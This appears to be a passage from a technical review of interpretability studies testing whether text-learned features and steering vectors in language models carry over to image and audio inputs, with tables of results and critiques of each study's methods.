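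| Image encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

They attribute the differences to how the encoders were trained. CLIP learns to match a summary of the whole image to its caption, while DINOv2 learns to encode the content of each patch. If a box covers a fifth of the picture, a random position falls inside it 20% of the time, so CLIP's score with Gemma-2-2B may be little better than chance. A "cat" feature that peaks on a patch of sofa still indicates that the model has detected a cat, but in a model that uses CLIP, an experimenter who reads only the patches showing the cat could miss the feature.

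### Removing and replacing objects

To test causal transfer, Kravets and colleagues took 100 COCO photographs, each with a target object covering 2% to 30% of the image. At the positions inside the object's box, they subtracted the text feature's direction to remove the object, or added another object's direction to replace it. They used a strength of 10 for both and intervened in the first three layers of Gemma. A language model then scored the new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description gained details that were not in the picture, and 2 if it worked without such additions. The table shows the mean scores with Gemma-2-2B. VisionSAE and PatchSAE are rival methods that steer with dictionaries trained on CLIP's own activations.

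| Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 with an ordinary adapter | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA with I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| VisionSAE | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | 0.65 | 0.99 |

VISTA with DINOv2 scored 35% higher than the best image-trained dictionary on removal and 47% higher on replacement. The removal results are weaker evidence than the replacement results because any disturbance strong enough to spoil the activations at an object's positions might stop the model from naming it, and Kravets and colleagues did not compare their directions with random ones. In 49 of the 100 removals, the description gained details that were not in the picture. In one example, a person with a red scarf replaced a cat on a couch.

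Replacement is harder to achieve by accident, because the model has to name a particular new object and stop naming the old one. It did both in 87 of 100 pictures. With CLIP as the encoder, the same procedure succeeded in only 11 of 100 pictures, and most of the published examples show no change in the description. This suggests that adding the direction for "dog" doesn't simply make the model write "dog" whatever it sees. Kravets and colleagues also tried the cat-to-dog edit at the text positions of one prompt, and the model described a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. The edit at the image positions had produced a description of a dog on the original couch.

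With an ordinary adapter, the same text directions in the same frozen language model replaced the object in only 3 of 100 pictures. So in these early layers, most of the causal transfer came from the special training. The test doesn't show whether text directions would work with an ordinary adapter at later layers, such as those after layer 18, where Venhoff and colleagues found alignment. The fixed strength may also have put the ordinary adapter at a disadvantage. If its image activations are much longer, adding the same vector changes their direction much less.

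### Recognisable alignment from layer 1

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached a different conclusion about early layers using Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. To get a direction for a concept such as "Jupiter", they took the activation at the word and subtracted the average activation over 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until its activations at a chosen layer had a high cosine similarity with that direction.

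An optimiser can usually find meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of one network. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built each image from components at many resolutions, and randomly shifted it and added noise while optimising it. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the final image depicted. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the direction for the word must have guided the optimiser towards the planet's visual features.

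They tried more than 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, when the question named the category, such as asking which animal was in the image, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. The test is easier for seasons, because a guess among the four would be right about a quarter of the time. Without the category named, only animals remained reliably recognisable. Famous people and nationalities failed at every layer with either type of question.

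At layers 15 and 20, recognition dropped sharply in nearly all the categories where it had been high, and by layers 25 and 30 it had only partly recovered. A smaller test with animals in another model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop. As Wybitul and colleagues point out, a failure at some layer may be due to the optimiser, so their method can demonstrate alignment but can't rule it out.

Synthesised images show that some picture fits the text direction, but not that ordinary photographs do. In a preliminary experiment, Wybitul and colleagues compared the text directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In Gemma 3's early and late layers, each direction had a higher average cosine with photographs of its own fruit than with those of the other, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the layers between, from about 15 to 22, both directions were closer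 to white noise than to either fruit. The averages don't show how well a direction would sort individual photographs.

### Why the measures point to different layers

The two studies examined different models. Venhoff and colleagues froze Gemma 2, so only a linear map could adapt images to its early layers. Gemma 3's language model was trained on images together with text, so its representations of the two could become more similar from the start.

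The measures would probably disagree even on one model. Reconstruction requires directions in the text dictionary to account for nearly the whole image activation, while a cosine with one concept requires only a small, consistent component along that concept's direction. In a hypothetical model, every image activation has length 10 after centring. Pictures of apples have a component of length 2 along the text direction for "apple", and other pictures have none. The cosine is then 0.2 for apples and 0 for everything else, which separates the pictures perfectly, so the layer would count as aligned by this measure. But if the text dictionary can rebuild only that component, it captures just 4 of the 100 units of squared length, and the layer would count as misaligned by reconstruction.

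The match rate is also stricter than the cosine, because the right feature has to be among the three strongest in the whole picture. If three or more irrelevant features have higher readings at early layers, the "apple" feature won't count as a match, even if its reading separates apples from oranges.

The results also depend on centring. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the average activation of a grey image before computing cosines, while Venhoff and colleagues applied the dictionary to the raw activations. An offset common to all images therefore adds to the reconstruction error and can activate irrelevant features, but the subtraction removes most of it from the cosines.

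Layer 18 is thus roughly where image activations as a whole began to look like text in one frozen model. The layer 1 results concern single concepts in a model trained on images. Someone who wants to use a text-only probe for a particular concept should measure that concept directly at the layer they plan to probe, instead of relying on either figure.

### When the language model has changed since

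Fine-tuning a language model on images makes a dictionary trained on the earlier model fit less well. If fine-tuning moves a sentence's activation from x to x + δ, the pre-threshold value of a feature with encoder direction e changes by e · δ. Features may therefore stop or start firing on text as well as on pictures. If the model also learns directions that the dictionary doesn't contain, their content ends up in the reconstruction error. A high error on pictures can then reflect the new weights, so it needs to be compared with the error on text in the same model.

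Training a new dictionary takes a lot of computation. Kravets and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope took about 20% as much computation as GPT-3. Relabelling the features for Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

Google DeepMind's newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models, most of which accept images. Its dictionaries were fitted to those models' own activations, so they can be tested on the same weights they were trained on. But their features are text-only directions only if the training activations included no image positions. Anyone using them to test transfer has to check the training data first, because a dictionary trained on both text and images can't show whether features learned from text alone carry over to images.

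### Pictures made of text

Some results that researchers describe as cross-modal involve no image input. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines drawings in ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and in SVG, a code format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active on prose about eyes in several languages and on the characters or shapes representing the eyes in drawn faces, which were @ signs in the ASCII face and circles in the SVG face. The researchers had removed all comments and labels that might have identified the parts.

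The feature depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but an @ sign after the top two lines of the head did. In the SVG file, the circle for the face had to come first, and the activation disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of it. In a drawing of a dog, moving the code for the mouth away from the eyes made a "mouth" feature most active on the dog's red collar.

The researchers also steered the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using features they had found on ordinary sentences. They asked the model for an SVG face similar to a smiling one in the prompt. Steering against a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and weaker steering produced a straight mouth. A feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

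All of these drawings reach the model as text tokens, without an encoder or adapter, and the model's training text contains plenty of SVG code, often near words describing what it draws. The study therefore doesn't test transfer between modalities as defined here. It does show that such features don't merely detect a word, since they also respond to arrangements of shapes without the object's name. That makes a response to photographs more plausible, but confirming it would require testing with photographs.

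### Words inside pictures

A picture that contains writing may activate a concept through its words. For example, a photograph of a sign saying "Golden Gate Bridge" reaches the model as image patches, but the model may still read the sign. This may have happened with some of the pictures for Claude's backdoor feature, since an advertisement for a keylogger probably describes the product in words.

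This ambiguity predates multimodal language models. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that responded to photographs of a person or character, to drawings, and to pictures of the written name. They called them multimodal neurons, although all of these inputs were images. They also showed that writing could override an object's appearance. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP's image encoder can therefore pass on the meaning of written words before a language model is involved.

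Wybitul and colleagues found the same effect in Gemma 3. Many of their synthesised images contained words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, even when they optimised for layer 1. They did not count these images, so some of the recognisable images may show that the model links a word to a picture of that word, not to what the object looks like.

Some of the reading happens in particular attention heads inside the language model. Each head in an attention block separately selects which positions to take information from. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies heads in Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 that specialise in reading text in images, and calls them OCR (optical character recognition) heads. It distinguishes them from retrieval heads, which find and copy passages from a long text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) instead finds that the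 two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, and concludes that reading mostly draws on a general ability to copy.

OCR heads handle more than written words, which makes it harder to tell reading from seeing. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) manually redirects these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to image positions that contain no writing, and the model then outputs words for what those positions show. The study also uses the heads' weights to translate image activations into words, and finds linguistic information in those activations from layer 0. This agrees with the early alignment in Gemma 3, but it is weaker evidence that directions learned only from text carry over to images. The heads' weights can translate between an image direction and a different text direction, so the information may be present without lying along the direction that a text-trained probe reads.

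Recognizing an object and reading its name can both run through the same heads, so an experimenter has to separate them through the choice of pictures. Four kinds are enough: the object without its name, the name without the object, both together, and neither. A feature that detects bridges should respond to an unlabelled bridge and stay low on a blank sheet with the word "bridge" on it. A feature that responds only to the sheet is detecting the word. If a feature responds to both, a high activation on a new photograph won't show whether the object or the written word caused it.

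## Steering images with text directions, and text with image directions

A text direction for sadness might respond to a picture only because the picture shows rain, since rain and sadness often go together in text. Steering helps to rule this out. If the direction really represented rain, adding it to the picture's activations should make the model's descriptions mention rain more often rather than sound sadder.

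A large enough push, however, can force an output that the model would never produce without steering. Suppose that happy and sad pictures differ by 5 units along a direction. Adding 5 units produces a change that occurs in ordinary use. Adding 50 produces an activation that no picture would cause, so the output reveals little about how the model represents pictures. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that, across steering methods for language models, stronger steering brings out more of the target behaviour but makes the output less useful, mainly when it pushes activations outside the region from which the model can generate valid text.

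The effect of even a moderate push at an image position has more than one possible explanation. Later layers move information between positions, so a "red" direction added to a picture could influence the answer much as a stray word in the prompt would, without changing how the model represents the picture.

### A "red" direction on a yellow-orange picture

Gan and colleagues (2025, published at ACL 2026) showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange picture. They took the direction of a "red" feature from Gemma Scope's dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, the text model underlying PaliGemma2-10B, and added it at the image positions in layer 20. As they increased the strength, the probability of the answer "orange" peaked at 50, and beyond 75 "red" became the most probable answer. In other runs, the answer for a green picture shifted through teal to blue, and the answer for a purple one shifted through pink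 to red.

In a post about the work, *text steers vision*, the team argues that steering changes how the model sees the picture, not just the words it produces. They never steered the position where the model writes its answer, so the effect had to reach it from the picture's positions. The intermediate colours are also evidence against the idea that steering just adds a stray word, since one might expect that to make "red" compete with "yellow" without making "orange" more likely.

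But the blending could still happen after the model has moved the colour information out of the image positions. If "orange" lies between "yellow" and "red" among the model's directions for colour words, adding the two at the answer position would also favour "orange". To help separate these explanations, an experimenter could take a picture with two yellow patches, add "red" at the positions of one patch, and ask about each in turn. If the model called only the altered patch red, the direction would have changed what the model represents there. The object replacements by Kravets and colleagues were local in this way, but they depended on a specially trained adapter.

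### Gains on visual questions

Gan and colleagues also tested whether steering makes models more accurate. They used one text vector for spatial relations in general and another for counting, and tested them on CV-Bench, a collection of questions about images. For each model and task, they searched over 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions, then tested the best setting on 150 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with their difference-of-means vectors, by where they added them.

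| Model and task | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, relations | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, relations | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, relations | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

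The largest gain was 7.3 points, or 11 of the 150 test questions. It came from steering text tokens in PaliGemma2-3B and from steering both text and image tokens in Idefics3. In the table, steering image tokens alone never gained more than five questions. Even if five answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06, so none of these image-token gains can reach the usual 5% level by itself, although five of the six changes were in the right direction. The best image-token gain with any method was 4.7 points, or seven questions, from a sparse autoencoder direction in Idefics3.

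Gains from steering text tokens are weak evidence about how a model represents images. In Idefics3, steering a question that follows the image can't change the image's activations, so the 6.7-point gain must come from how the model uses those activations. In PaliGemma2, image and question positions exchange information in both directions, so it is less clear how steering the text produces a gain.

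A vector for spatial relations in general doesn't specify whether the cup is to the left or right of the bowl, so it may improve answers simply by making the model give more weight to position. The effect also wasn't specific to the matching concept, since the vector for attributes such as colour improved answers about spatial relations too. Gan and colleagues compared steering with written instructions, and the instructions changed accuracy by at most two points, but this comparison doesn't replace a test with a random vector of the same length.

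Gan and colleagues then used the chosen layers and strengths on five other datasets, where some gains were much larger. On CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 29 to 39 points). On What'sUp-A, which contains photographs of pairs of household objects, a probe direction raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy by 15.8 points. Sampling error can't explain these gains. However, for each dataset, Gan and colleagues used a small validation set to choose between steering the text tokens, the image tokens or both, and their results table doesn't separate the three. Text vectors can therefore improve a model's answers to questions about pictures, but the evidence that they do so by changing the image tokens' activations is weak.

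### Steering text and pictures in the same model

A unified model allows a more direct test because it can output pictures. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues steered UniAR (8 billion parameters), Liquid (7 billion) and the larger Emu3.5. All three generate text and image tokens one at a time with the same weights. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, while the other two models use image tokens designed for reconstructing pixels.

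The team chose eight concepts, each with two poles. Four describe people or whole scenes: happy or sad, old or young, dirty or clean, and chaotic or peaceful. The other four are visual: large or small, near or far, right or left, and red or blue. For each concept, they made 100 minimal pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of pictures edited towards the two poles. To get the text vector, they took the difference between the two sentences' activations at the last word and averaged it over all pairs. They computed the image vector the same way, after averaging each picture's activations over all image positions. They scaled every vector to length 1.

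They then steered the models on 20 neutral scenes per concept. The image prompt described the scene in full, while the text prompt asked the model to describe its day in the city and mention the scene's main subject, such as a traffic cone. They added the vector at every generated token and, for text, also at the words for the subject. Transferred vectors were computed without any examples from the modality they steered.

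Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the results. It received a steered and an unsteered output in random order and chose which showed more of one pole, for example "happy", or declared a tie, which counted as a failure. The team picked the pole at random, so the judge could not score well just by spotting which output looked odd. On 320 separate pairs, the judge's agreement with the majority vote of three human reviewers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good enough for comparing averages, but differences of a few hundredths mean little.

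The share of correct judgements at one strength is the concept rate. Plotting it against strength gives a curve, and the normalised area under the curve, AUC, summarises it in one number from 0 to 1. (This is not the AUROC of a classifier.) Recovery compares a transferred vector with the one that comes from the target modality:

Recovery in images = AUC(text → image) / AUC(image → image)

Recovery in text = AUC(image → text) / AUC(text → text)

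A value of 0 means the transferred vector doesn't steer at all, and 1 means it steers as well as the native one. The table shows averages over models and over early, middle and late ranges of layers, with concepts ordered by their recovery in text.

| Concept | Text to image | Image to text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 1.06 | 0.70 |
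| Dirty or clean | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Old or young | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Right or left | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Zeng and colleagues found causal transfer in both directions for most concepts. A random disturbance is unlikely to explain this, because the same vector had to move the output towards one pole when added and the other when subtracted.

### What a recovery of 1.04 means

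A mean recovery above 1 suggests that text vectors steer images slightly better than image-derived vectors do. They do in Emu3.5 and Liquid, but mostly because those models' image-derived vectors are weak. In the middle layers, image-derived vectors reached an AUC of 0.83 on images in UniAR, compared with 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Text vectors that steered equally well in UniAR and Liquid, with an AUC of 0.55, would have a recovery of 0.66 in UniAR and 1.28 in Liquid. Recovery therefore can't be used to rank models by how much their text and image representations share.

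The means also give little weight to left and right, the concept that failed. Zeng and colleagues left out a ratio when the native vector had an AUC below 0.2, which removed most of that concept's values. If all eight concepts counted equally, the means would be 0.94 and 0.62.

Recovery doesn't compare the vectors at equal strength either. The team extended each range until some outputs broke down, and for pictures the limit was higher with text-derived vectors than with image-derived ones. The limits were 15 for text-derived vectors and 10 for image-derived ones in UniAR, 5 and 1.5 in Emu3.5, and 1.5 and 0.5 in Liquid. A text-derived vector may therefore need a higher strength than an image-derived one to have a similar effect.

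Steering at these strengths did not usually ruin the images. At 60% of the maximum strength, the concept rate had passed 90% of its highest value, while a separate image coherence score was still at about 90% of its unsteered level. Steering damaged text more. For text, the concept rate peaked at about 40% of the maximum strength, where fluency had already fallen to roughly three quarters of its normal level, and fluency collapsed at higher strengths. The judge was told to accept broken or repetitive text if it clearly showed the concept, so part of the AUC for text comes from these low-quality outputs.

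A second measure, which doesn't use a language model as judge, shows weaker effects. The team made two edited versions of each model's unsteered image, one towards each pole of the concept, and measured which version the steered image resembled more. In UniAR, text vectors moved the images in the intended direction for every concept except size and left–right. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the images shifted by only a few points on a scale of 100. This measure compares whole images, so it could miss a changed facial expression that the judge would detect, but it suggests that many of the successes in those two models were small changes.

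### Left, right and size

The failure of the text vectors for left and right to steer images is weak evidence against transfer, because these vectors had little effect on text either. In UniAR, the text vector barely steered text, although the image vector steered images with moderate success. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the text vector had only minor effects on text.

The method may also be a poor fit for this concept. Averaging over all image positions discards much of the information about where an object is, since a vase on the left and the same vase on the right produce similar sets of patches. And the experimenters added the same vector at every position, although moving an object requires different changes on the two sides of the picture. This helps reconcile the result with the gains on spatial questions that Gan and colleagues reported, because their vector only had to bring out the general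 topic of spatial relations, not distinguish left from right.

Size is harder to explain. Text vectors for size steered images with a mean recovery of 1.12, but image vectors for size recovered only 0.32 of the effect on text. The text vectors could make the models write about large or small things, so the prompt did not prevent the models from expressing size. The image vector may capture how much of the frame an object fills rather than how large the object is, but the edits for near and far also changed how much of the frame the subject filled, and those vectors reached 0.82. The two size vectors are almost at right angles in UniAR, so a text vector can steer images without pointing in the same direction as the image vector for that concept.

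### Formal clothes, French roofs and vague answers

Zeng and colleagues then tested concepts that seem to belong to one modality. They used only UniAR, and their results are mostly descriptions of examples.

For formality, the sentence pairs differed only in wording, as in "I need to go" and "I gotta go". The vector made text more formal, reducing the number of contractions in 20 messages to a friend from 49 to zero. When the team added the same vector during image generation, using prompts that didn't mention clothing or style, people appeared in suits, laundry lay in neat stacks and a menu became plain and typeset.

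The English–French vector came from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. In pictures, it produced mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and a vintage car, and turned writing into made-up words that looked French. It also made people look more feminine. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed there at every steering strength. A similar vector for English and Chinese mostly added lettering.

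To steer text with an image direction, the team made a vector for low resolution by reducing pictures to 48 by 48 pixels. Steering text with this vector made the descriptions short and vague. One answer had 36 words, compared with 65 without steering, and in it the model mentioned a blurry view and wrote that it was not sure what it was doing. Answers had 57 to 73 words when the team used random directions or other vectors of the same magnitude, so steering alone doesn't explain the shortening.

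The formal clothing could mean that UniAR has a general concept of formality that covers both wording and dress. It could also mean that formal wording is associated with offices, and offices with suits. The French case favours association. Mansard roofs often appear near French text, or in pictures with French captions, but they aren't the visual form of the French language. The change in how people looked is even harder to explain by the meaning of the sentence pairs. Association could therefore also explain the formal clothing.

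The stacked laundry is better evidence for a general concept, because folding laundry has little to do with offices, but it may only reflect a link between formality and tidiness. One could test this by asking for pictures of, for example, a wedding on a beach. A concept of formality should change the guests' clothes and keep the beach, while an association with offices should start to replace the beach with an office. If the concept is shared, a vector made from pictures of formal and casual clothes should also remove contractions from text. Zeng and colleagues don't report either test.

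Someone who wants more formal-looking pictures may not care why the vector works. But a probe that responds to something that usually appears with a concept will give false positives when that thing appears without the concept.

### Image directions read just before the answer

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) also steered text with directions made from pictures, using six models that take images but write only text. They used 100 pairs of pictures per concept, such as the same scene with and without a cat, and steered about 5,000 test cases. At the best layer, success rates averaged across the six models were 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice.

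Deng and colleagues took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This makes them less purely visual than the vectors of Zeng and colleagues, who averaged over the image positions. For emotions, the prompt was "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image." The activation at the last token probably contains the answer in a form already suited to writing it. Adding it to another prompt shows that the model can reuse this information, but not that the image positions contain a direction that also works on text. The differences between categories are also hard to interpret, because the prompt for objects only asked for a concise description, while the one for emotions named the kind of answer wanted.

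Their check of the vectors has the same limitation. They measured how much the matching word's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) rose when they added a vector to the activations for pictures without the concept, and divided this by the rise that pictures with the concept caused. The ratio was between 0.78 and 0.98. But the vector is the average difference between the two sets of pictures' activations at the last token, so one would expect a high ratio if the later layers respond roughly in proportion to their input, whether or not the concept is shared with text.

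Deng and colleagues set the steering strength at 1, which adds exactly the average difference between the two sets of pictures. At a strength of 5, the text's overall similarity to the concept kept rising, but the success rate for interventions in the last layers collapsed because the model could no longer write coherently. Steering this strongly makes results hard to interpret.

Deng and colleagues also subtracted the vectors for objects that were in the picture. The models then mentioned those objects much less often, yet the exponential of the word's logit rose by a factor of a million or more. They suggest that the model was compensating for the missing information. A simpler possibility is that the intervention raised every word's logit by the same amount. If each logit rose by 14, each exponential would grow about a millionfold, but no probability would change. A comparison with other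 words would show whether the target word's logit rose more than theirs.

### Why another study found transfer in one direction

Wang and Li (2026), in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*, reached a different conclusion. Zeng and colleagues report that Wang and Li's text vectors transferred well to image generation, but their image vectors had little effect on text.

The disagreement is partly a matter of degree. Zeng and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two of their three models, and its size depended on the layer. Mean recovery in text was 0.37 in the early layers of Liquid, 0.39 in the middle and 0.91 in the late ones, compared with 0.46, 0.59 and 0.87 in Emu3.5. Anyone who studied only the early or middle layers of these models would also have concluded that transfer works mainly from text to images.

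The models differ as well. Wang and Li worked mainly with BAGEL, which has one set of weights for understanding and another for generating images. The two sets exchange information through shared attention in every layer, but a vector moved from one to the other passes through feed-forward blocks that never processed the activations it came from. BAGEL also produces text token by token and images by a process related to diffusion. Kang and seven co-authors (2026) also found that design mattered when they trained unified models on either image understanding or image generation. Training on one task consistently improved the other in models with fully shared weights and a single visual encoder, but had little or no such effect in loosely coupled models. Their experiments tested training, not steering, but they make the separate weights a plausible cause.

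Wang and Li also found limited transfer from images to text in models that generate images token by token, so separate weights can't be the whole explanation. The way they built their vectors may also have limited transfer. They used minimal pairs of texts for both the text and the image vectors, while Zeng and colleagues used edited pictures for the image vectors. Two pictures generated from different prompts usually differ in more than the intended concept. Editing avoids much of this, so the resulting vectors should isolate the concept better.

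Wang and Li also measured the effect on answers to closed questions, whereas Zeng and colleagues let the models write freely. Closed questions can hide a small effect. A vector for camera height raised the probability that UniAR would complete a sentence about the camera's position with "below" from 3.7% to 12.8%, but the most likely word stayed the same. Closed questions can also be more sensitive than free writing. A vector for motion blur raised the probability that UniAR would call a runner "blurry" from 6% to 99%, a much clearer effect than it had on free descriptions. So the format alone doesn't predict which study should find more transfer.

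The two studies use different models, vectors and outputs, so we can't tell from their results which difference matters most. An experiment would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the method if it steered BAGEL at several depths with vectors from edited picture pairs, and scored both free text and closed answers.

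## Text directions tested on speech and other sounds

A recording of someone shouting "I'm furious" expresses anger in both the words and the voice. If a direction for anger learned from text activates on this recording, the words alone may be the cause. Writing in pictures causes a similar problem, but an experimenter can usually choose pictures without writing. Speech nearly always contains words, so the experimenter has to keep the words the same and change the voice.

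Researchers therefore need to test what someone says separately from how they say it (the pitch, timing and loudness known as prosody) and from who is speaking. Non-speech sounds, such as barking, avoid this problem because they contain no words.

### Spoken words

Text directions are most likely to work on the words in speech, because some audio models internally turn speech into something close to text. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) looked for such an internal transcript with the logit lens. This method applies the matrix that the model normally uses at the end to score every token in its vocabulary to an activation from an intermediate layer instead. In effect, it treats each token's row in that matrix as a direction.

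In the last layer of the speech model Ultravox, 34% of the tokens that Billa read from audio positions appeared in the true transcript. Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the language model inside Ultravox. The copy's answers agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's on the topics of news stories (Cohen's kappa 0.94) but barely agreed on sentiment (0.14), where losing a single "not" can reverse the answer.

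Billa also removed, at nine layers at once, a set of directions that predicted the transcript's first word. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while removing equally many random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. Guessing would score about 50% on the two-way sentiment task, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Because Billa also removed the directions while the model was writing, the result may reflect damage to its writing more than to its understanding of speech.

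Steering vectors from text can also help with spoken questions. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 100 written maths problems to compute how a cue to reason step by step changed the activation at the end of the prompt. They added the average change to the last few layers of four audio models. This raised average accuracy on spoken maths and science questions by 0.8 to 4.4 points over using the cue alone. Vectors from spoken problems raised it by 0.4 to 3.1 points. They did not test random vectors for comparison. The gains aren't evidence that text directions respond to a speaker's voice, because the vector encourages a way of answering and the questions' content is in their words.

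### The same words in a different voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests audio models on recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in different emotional voices. Five audio models identified the emotion in 16.5% to 34.9% of the recordings, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The benchmark also includes speech whose words and tone conflict, and wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs.

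Without such controls, a model can infer part of how someone speaks from the words alone. Readers usually emphasise nouns and verbs more than words like "the", so a text model can guess some of the emphasis without hearing it. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) measures how much the sound adds. The best speech model was 16.5 points more accurate than the best text model at identifying emphasised words.

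In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested word directions on pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same or nearly the same words with a different intonation or emotion. They used the logit lens to compare the scores for words such as "question" and "statement" at the position where the model was about to answer. The word scores at the best layer separated the recordings with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 in eight of the 11 combinations of model and dataset left after excluding data that a model had trained on.

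The models often made little use of this information. On questions and statements, hearing the recording helped Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 3 only 30% to 36% as much as a written description of the intonation did. A linear probe separated questions from statements perfectly in DeSTA2.5-Audio, but the model answered "statement" every time. This model also receives a transcript from the speech recogniser Whisper, and question marks in the transcript could explain the perfect separation.

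Text in the prompt can also override the voice. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave six audio models text that contradicted the speaker's emotion, gender or sarcasm. On average, the models' answers followed the text in 78% of cases. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe on the audio encoder identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy, so the model had the correct information available. Blocking attention from the model's output tokens to the false claim in layers 10 to 21 reduced the share of free-form answers that followed the claim from 100% to 38%.

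When a text direction for "male" is read at the last token, it may therefore reflect a written claim instead of the voice. As with images, reading it at the recording's token positions avoids this if the recording comes before the text.

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) read the audio positions in Qwen3-Omni for 140 recordings, 83 of non-speech sounds and 57 of speech. Each recording came before a question with four possible answers. For each answer, they found the best rank its first token reached at any audio position in the middle layers, and they took the answer with the best rank as the prediction. They then replaced the recording and kept the text the same.

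The prediction was correct 40.0% of the time with the real recording, 32.2% with a different recording from the same category, and 21.8% with silence. These figures give each answer position equal weight, and guessing would give 25%. So the word directions carried some information about the sound, but not much by this measure. In individual examples, only 4% to 30% of a recording's positions carried the relevant concept, so averaging over all positions could hide it.

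Fan and colleagues also replaced recordings with the model's own written captions. Across 1,000 recordings, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy was 7.6 points higher with the sound than with the caption, and 11.1 points higher for non-speech sounds. For one recording of a roar, "lion" ranked highly at the audio positions and the model answered correctly. When given its caption instead, it answered "wolf".

### Neurons shared by text and sound

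Lin and colleagues used text to change models' answers about audio. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, whose language models had been trained further on audio, and DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had stayed frozen. The four tasks covered nine animal sounds, five emotions, two speaker genders and eight spoken languages, for a total of 24 labels. Each task had 500 recordings. For each label, they wrote five sentences, such as "The speaker feels angry."

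For each label, they averaged every feed-forward neuron's activation over the audio positions of the matching recordings. They did the same for the matching sentences, then calculated how distinctive each neuron was for label c in each modality:

s(c) = μ(c) − average of μ(c′) over the other labels c′

where μ(c) is the neuron's average activation for label c. They ranked neurons from all layers by this score, took the top k for sound and the top k for text, and kept those on both lists. To measure overlap, they used a k of 100 or 200. Qwen2.5-Omni has about 530,000 such neurons.

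The overlap is the number of neurons on both the sound and text lists divided by the number on at least one. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, it averaged 0.17 for matching labels. With lists of the 100 most distinctive neurons, that is about 30 shared neurons, while two random lists would usually share none. But mismatched labels, such as angry voices and sentences about happiness, shared about 20, so most of the overlap wasn't specific to the emotion.

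The average overlap for matching labels ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 across all models and tasks. It was significantly higher than for mismatched labels in all nine combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues could test. They could not run this test on gender, because its two labels can be paired in only two ways.

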